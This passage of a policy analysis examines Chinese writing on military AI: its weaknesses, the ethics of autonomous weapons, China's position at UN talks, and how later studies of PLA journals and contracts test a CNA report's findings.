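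The second weakness is data. Luo Fengqi argued in PLA Daily in February 2020 that deep-learning systems, which learn patterns from large numbers of examples, are hard to interpret and "extremely vulnerable to attacks". Errors in recognising images or voices could lead an autonomous weapon to miss a disguise or mistake a decoy for a real target. The cognitive warfare methods that the PLA might use against an enemy's computers would therefore also work against its own. False data could also cause an early-warning system of the kind that PLA Daily recommended in 2026 to wrongly predict an attack.

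The third weakness is inflexibility. Luo and another writer, Wang Chunfu, pointed out that AI could master Go but solved problems only within a fixed range, so a new weapon or tactic might defeat it. General-purpose models have since made AI far less narrow, so this criticism is now the most out of date. However, better models do not protect a power station from attack, and they can still receive false data.

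### Killing and responsibility

The ethical concerns also fall into three groups. Several writers feared that autonomous weapons would kill indiscriminately, because they might fail to tell civilians from soldiers and would feel no compassion or guilt. Chen Dongheng and Li Xinan claimed that a third of the people killed by recent US drone strikes abroad were civilians. Humans operated those drones, so the figure, even if correct, is not evidence about machines that choose their own targets. It is more relevant to the second concern, that people who kill from a distance grow numb to it. Wu Jiaxi and Qiao Pu warned that war could come to feel like a "line of code", and others compared it to a video game.

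The third concern is who should answer for a wrongful death. Zhao and Zhang's candidates include programmers, arms dealers, purchasers, field commanders and even the weapon itself. Wu and Qiao feared that sharing responsibility so widely would leave nobody feeling guilty.

In January 2018 Chen Cong, a legal writer, proposed an answer that depends on the machine's role:

- If the system decides by itself, as some air defences must, the developer is liable.
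- If people and machines decide together, the people answer for human error.
- If the system only supplies information and predictions, the commander is responsible.

This is clearer than most of the proposals in the sample, but it gives commanders a perverse incentive. The more autonomy they give a weapon, the less they have to answer for, even though they chose to use it.

### China's position at the United Nations

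Pollpeter and Kerrigan took these worries as a sign that China might be open to discussing rules for military AI. Several writers wanted international standards, though few said what the standards should contain. Yuan Yi went furthest, proposing that one major power, without saying which, be the first to promise not to develop highly automated weapons or use them offensively. In December 2020 Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, then president of the Brookings Institution, called for official talks between China and the United States.

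The two countries have made little progress. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But both later declined to join a declaration on responsible military AI, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. In July 2026, the head of the UN's disarmament research institute was still urging them to talk about military AI (Yang, 2026, *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*).

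China's official position was always narrower than the one in the newspaper articles. In April 2018 it told a UN group of government experts that it wanted to ban only fully autonomous lethal weapons and that the development of AI technology should not be restricted. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on arms such as landmines and blinding lasers.

The 2018 definition had five parts, as *China's position on autonomous weapons* explains. The weapon must be lethal, act without human control throughout its task, be impossible to stop once activated, kill regardless of conditions or targets, and learn by itself from its surroundings. In 2022 China proposed banning weapons with all five features and regulating the rest. An engineer could take a weapon out of the banned class by adding an off switch. Few commanders would want a weapon they could not stop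 and that ignored what it hit, so the ban would restrict the PLA little. In the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), Gerald Mako notes that China kept this threshold throughout the 2025 talks, and argues that it leaves room for weapons that people merely supervise.

China says it supports a binding treaty on autonomous weapons "when the conditions are mature" (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons*, 2025), but it first wants agreement on what these weapons are and what the rules should cover. A week after the statement, 156 states backed a UN resolution urging progress on the issue. China abstained, and the United States and Russia voted against it.

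On 4 September 2026 the experts agreed on a description of these weapons that is much broader than China's. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained shortly before its adoption that the description depends on what a system "is capable of", whatever its designers intended. It covers a weapon that picks its own targets from a general class, but not one that people send against a particular formation they have identified. It would probably cover the machines that Lu described in 2018, which find targets and attack on their own. China's five-part definition would exclude those machines as long as somebody could call them back.

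China joined the consensus and welcomed the result the following week, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of the preparatory meeting. The result met part of China's condition for a treaty but did not commit China to a wider ban. The agreed description covers the weapons under discussion, and states have yet to decide which to prohibit. China also asked for the next stage to proceed by consensus, which would let any state block an agreement.

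That next stage began at the convention's review conference in November 2026. Delegates agreed to develop rules by 2028, as reported in Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The broadcaster Channel NewsAsia reported that opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia had weakened the agreement, which leaves open whether the rules will be legally binding.

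## How later analysts have used and tested the report

### What other analysts took from it

Two American analysts cited CNA's report as background in 2024. *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* (Stokes, 2024) cites it to explain the three stages of Chinese military modernisation. Stokes presented the paper as testimony on 1 February to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Stokes works at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank separate from CNA.

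Stokes defines intelligentization as adding AI, quantum computing, big data and other new technologies. This is looser than CNA's account, in which quantum computers are only a hoped-for source of computing power. Stokes does not mention here that most of the Chinese articles left intelligent warfare undefined, but does warn the commissioners that public information about AI systems in PLA service was sparse and that none of the PLA's weapons appeared to have "meaningful levels of autonomy enabled by AI".

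Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, cites CNA twice, once in a list of earlier research and once to support a statement that "Chinese strategic thinkers" expect AI to make operations faster and more effective. That phrase overstates the standing of the newspaper writers CNA cites, two of whom believed that an EEG could inject thoughts into a brain. Bresnick does not include CNA's warnings about its newspaper sources with the citation, but gives similar warnings about the journal articles at the centre of the study.

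Later analysts have better preserved the caveats on the report's central finding. Academic writing on China's defence AI cites the finding as the conclusion of a survey of state media and includes the reasoning that the PLA cannot develop doctrine for AI until it agrees on what AI is. None of these citations concerns CNA's warning about first strikes, where omitting a caveat would do the most harm.

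### Other kinds of evidence

Later researchers have relied less on newspapers. A signed column in PLA Daily shows what the military is willing to print for its own soldiers. Wang and colleagues suggest that news reports follow the Party's position more closely than academic papers do, and may leave out inconvenient weaknesses. Specialists write journal articles for one another, so they have more reason to describe what doesn't work, though a paper on an algorithm doesn't prove that any unit will use it. Purchases show what somebody in the PLA wanted enough to pay for, but they reveal nothing about secret programmes, and a signed contract is not evidence that the product worked.

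Much of this research comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where Bresnick works. Ryan Fedasiuk of CSET had already used journals as sources in *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities*, published in August 2020. *Harnessed Lightning*, CSET's study of contracts, came out in October 2021, the same month as CNA's report. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examined a larger set of contracts. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined the PLA's requests for proposals, which invite companies to bid.

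| Study | Period covered | Size | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fedasiuk | to mid-2020 | 58 journal articles | Chinese experts feared that US advances in AI would weaken China's deterrent |
| CSET, *Harnessed Lightning* | April to November 2020 | 343 contracts | The PLA was investing about as much in AI as the US military |
| Bresnick | 2020 to 2022 | 130 journal articles, 59 studied closely | Many experts distrusted AI and doubted the PLA's data, sensors and networks |
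| McFaul and colleagues | 2023 and 2024 | 2,857 contract awards | State firms and defence institutes led, but newer suppliers also won many contracts |
| Probasco and colleagues | 2023 and 2024 | more than 9,000 requests for proposals | The PLA was experimenting with AI in every domain of war |
| Wang and colleagues | January 2024 to July 2025 | more than 100 journal articles and news items | Research concentrated on finding and striking targets faster |

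Wang and colleagues do not list CNA's report among their references, and they present their study as an update of earlier RAND work, so the findings they share with CNA probably did not come from its report.

### Distrust of AI

Bresnick read all 130 articles and closely studied the 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. PLA affiliates wrote 20 of these, people in the defence industry wrote 16, and academics at universities outside the PLA wrote 12. Writers with other or unknown affiliations wrote the remaining 11.

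Many of these authors did not trust the technology. They argued that nobody can explain how a neural network reaches its answer, which gives a commander little reason to accept its advice. Some feared that a system people could not control might start or widen a war, and others feared that a biased algorithm would raise false alarms. Testing would only partly help, because no one can test a weapon in every situation it may face. A drone that works alone also needs to be tested again in a swarm.

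The PLA was short of data partly because it still recorded some on paper and seldom digitised it, according to authors at the Dalian Naval Academy. China has also not fought a war for more than four decades, and its exercises lack the scale and intensity of combat, so a system trained on them may behave differently in battle. Even a war would not entirely solve the problem, because algorithms usually learn from examples that someone has labelled with what each object really was, and an enemy's decoys make those labels unreliable. Wang and colleagues found that articles from 2024 and 2025 described the same shortage.

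Most of the experts also thought the United States was ahead. Authors at Tsinghua University wrote that Chinese military AI was "still in its infancy", which Bresnick thinks may be an overstatement.

These findings show that Chinese experts were not uniformly enthusiastic, but they cannot show how common the doubts were. Bresnick chose the 59 articles because they discussed obstacles and the other 71 did not. Bresnick also counted some recommendations as admissions of weakness, reasoning that open criticism of the PLA could damage a career. That is reasonable, but an engineer who asks for better sensors may be seeking research funding rather than admitting a weakness. The complaint that AI can handle only narrow tasks is as dated in these articles as it is in the newspapers CNA used.

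### Kill chains

The research that Wang and colleagues reviewed is more practical than the newspaper forecasts of machines hidden in the deep sea. Much of it concerns the kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to destroying it. PLA researchers were working on how to recognise radar jamming, sharpen underwater images, track ships and plan a missile's path. One team at the Air Force Engineering University tried to predict what unmanned aircraft were meant to do. A defender who can tell an attack drone from a decoy wastes fewer missiles, so this work is directly relevant to Tao's argument that cheap swarms could exhaust an expensive defence.

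Each of these projects would speed up one part of the OODA loop. Others aim to connect the parts by combining data from different services, coordinating groups of drones and keeping communications open under attack. In January 2026, Chinese state television reported that researchers at the National University of Defense Technology were testing software that would let one operator control more than 200 drones. Wang and colleagues still describe swarms as under active development rather than mature.

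The emphasis on weapons partly reflects which journals Wang and colleagues used. The 16 journals include *Tactical Missile Technology* and *Modern Defense Technology*, which are bound to contain many papers about weapons. Some of the journals do not offer full texts online, so the researchers had only an abstract or summary for some papers.

PLA Daily also published one or two articles a month on how AI could strengthen kill chains. At least on this point, the newspaper is a fair guide to what military researchers were doing.

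### Who writes about escalation

Pollpeter and Kerrigan found no discussion of escalation in the newspaper articles they studied, and Wang and colleagues found little in theirs. Wang and colleagues suggest that PLA researchers may not appreciate the risk, may discuss it only in restricted journals, or may leave it to civilians. In Bresnick's study, by contrast, most of the scholars cited thought new technologies could encourage pre-emptive strikes and arms races and make escalation harder to control.

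The studies differ largely because of how their articles were chosen. Bresnick searched for AI or machine learning together with "deterrence", "nuclear weapons" or "strategic stability", a term for conditions in which neither side has much reason to strike first. Another search combined AI with "weapon". Searches like these find people who worry about escalation. Several of the articles came from international relations journals such as *Foreign Affairs Review* and *Global Review*. Wang and colleagues read mainly technical journals, where an author explaining missile guidance has little reason to discuss how a war might spread.

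Bresnick's results show that some Chinese defence experts were writing about escalation at almost the same time, so readers of CNA's report cannot infer from the silence in PLA Daily that such experts had ignored it. Officers who plan operations may still not read these experts' work. PLA affiliates wrote only a third of the 59 articles, and Bresnick does not claim that any of the authors had influence.

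Some of the concern is also one-sided. Wang and colleagues quote a September 2024 PLA Daily article in which Pei, Shi and Huo warned that autonomous weapons would lower the threshold for military action. CNA's writers had made much the same argument about governments in general, but Pei, Shi and Huo applied it to "an individual hegemonic country", by which Chinese writers usually mean the United States.

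### What the PLA was buying

Pollpeter and Kerrigan predicted that the PLA would adopt AI before its writers had settled what intelligent warfare was. Purchasing records support the prediction about adoption, since they show that the PLA was already buying AI during the newspaper debate. The contracts in CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* date from the last months of CNA's sample. According to Stokes, they covered seven areas, including autonomous vehicles, logistics, electronic warfare, command and target recognition. CSET judged the PLA's investment in AI to be roughly equal to the US military's.

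Outsiders can check *Harnessed Lightning* more easily than CNA's report because CSET's *Raw Data Used in the Production of Harnessed Lightning* contains all 343 contract notices.

The later contracts were mostly small. McFaul and colleagues found values for 2,090 of them, which totalled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. The PLA published 1,039 AI-related awards between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of 20%, although McFaul and colleagues give it as 16%. Nearly three quarters of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts were companies that reported no state ownership, though many may still have informal ties to the state.

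Some of the requests for proposals resemble the newspaper forecasts. One sought a system to control more than 80 airborne craft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others sought software to make and detect deepfakes, which are similar to the fabricated sounds and images Chong described. Many of the projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, so Probasco and colleagues think the projects were probably trials. They do not know whether the requests produced anything the PLA adopted. Readers cannot consult the requests because they are no longer online and Probasco and colleagues withheld references to individual documents.

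Probasco and colleagues omit a caveat from their summary, where they write that the PLA views decision-support software as a way to compensate for weak officers. In their conclusions, they write only that the PLA "may be particularly interested" in the software for this reason, and this wording fits the evidence better.

### Whether the PLA has a doctrine

Neither CNA nor Bassler and Noon found an official definition of intelligent warfare. Nearly three years later, in June 2024, Bresnick wrote that the PLA had still not released official guidance on its concepts for this kind of war. By then the word "intelligentization" was well established in official documents, including the 2021 five-year plan, under which the military was to develop all three stages together.

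Bresnick adds that the definitions remain "purposefully vague". In the CNA report, Pollpeter and Kerrigan treated the missing definition as a sign of an unfinished debate. If Bresnick is right, leaders may also be keeping the term vague so that it can cover whatever the technology later makes possible, and the debate might never produce a definition.

Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, argues that the PLA had settled on intelligentized warfare before CNA published its report. Mayer cites the 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, which Mayer says makes intelligentized warfare the dominant model of future conflict and so "codifies" AI, autonomy and cognitive operations in Chinese strategy. That edition comes from the PLA's National Defense University and is a different work from the 2013 book of the same name by the Academy of Military Sciences.

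The 2020 book notes the rapid development of military intelligentization around the world and includes intelligentization among the capabilities that the PLA's services need to develop. These passages are good evidence that the idea had entered the teaching of senior officers, but they don't explain how to fight with those capabilities.

Mayer's essay gives no page references to the book and quotes no definition of intelligentized warfare from it. Mayer also claims that the book presents AI as a way to speed up centralised decisions, but cites for this a 2022 article by the American scholar Taylor Fravel that is missing from the reference list. Probasco and colleagues cite the same edition, in translation, for the doctrine that success in any domain depends on information dominance, an idea that belongs to informatization.

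An official term can come years before the doctrine for it, as it did with informatization. A doctrine for intelligentized warfare would specify which targets an air defence brigade's software may attack without human approval, who takes over if communications fail, and how crewed and uncrewed units should divide the work. CNA's writers disagreed about the first question, and a textbook can call intelligentized warfare the future without resolving it.

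Multi-domain precision warfare, which the Pentagon described in 2022 as the PLA's new "core operational concept", is a more serious challenge to CNA's conclusion. Under this concept, the PLA would attack the links that hold US forces together, such as satellite communications and supply systems, rather than destroy those forces ship by ship and tank by tank. Stokes argues that AI is critical to this because finding the weak points during a battle requires processing information faster than people can.

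The PLA therefore seems to have agreed on at least one major use for AI, which is close to the strategy of paralysis that Dahm described in 2020. The concept, as described by Stokes and by Probasco and colleagues, does not settle how much commanders should leave to machines. CNA's finding of no consensus holds up better on that question than on what the PLA wants AI to do.

Bresnick's wording is also consistent with the PLA having written a doctrine but not released it. Newspapers, journals and unclassified contracts would be unlikely to reveal such a doctrine. The affirmations of human command that Lim counted in PLA Daily would not rule out more permissive secret orders either.
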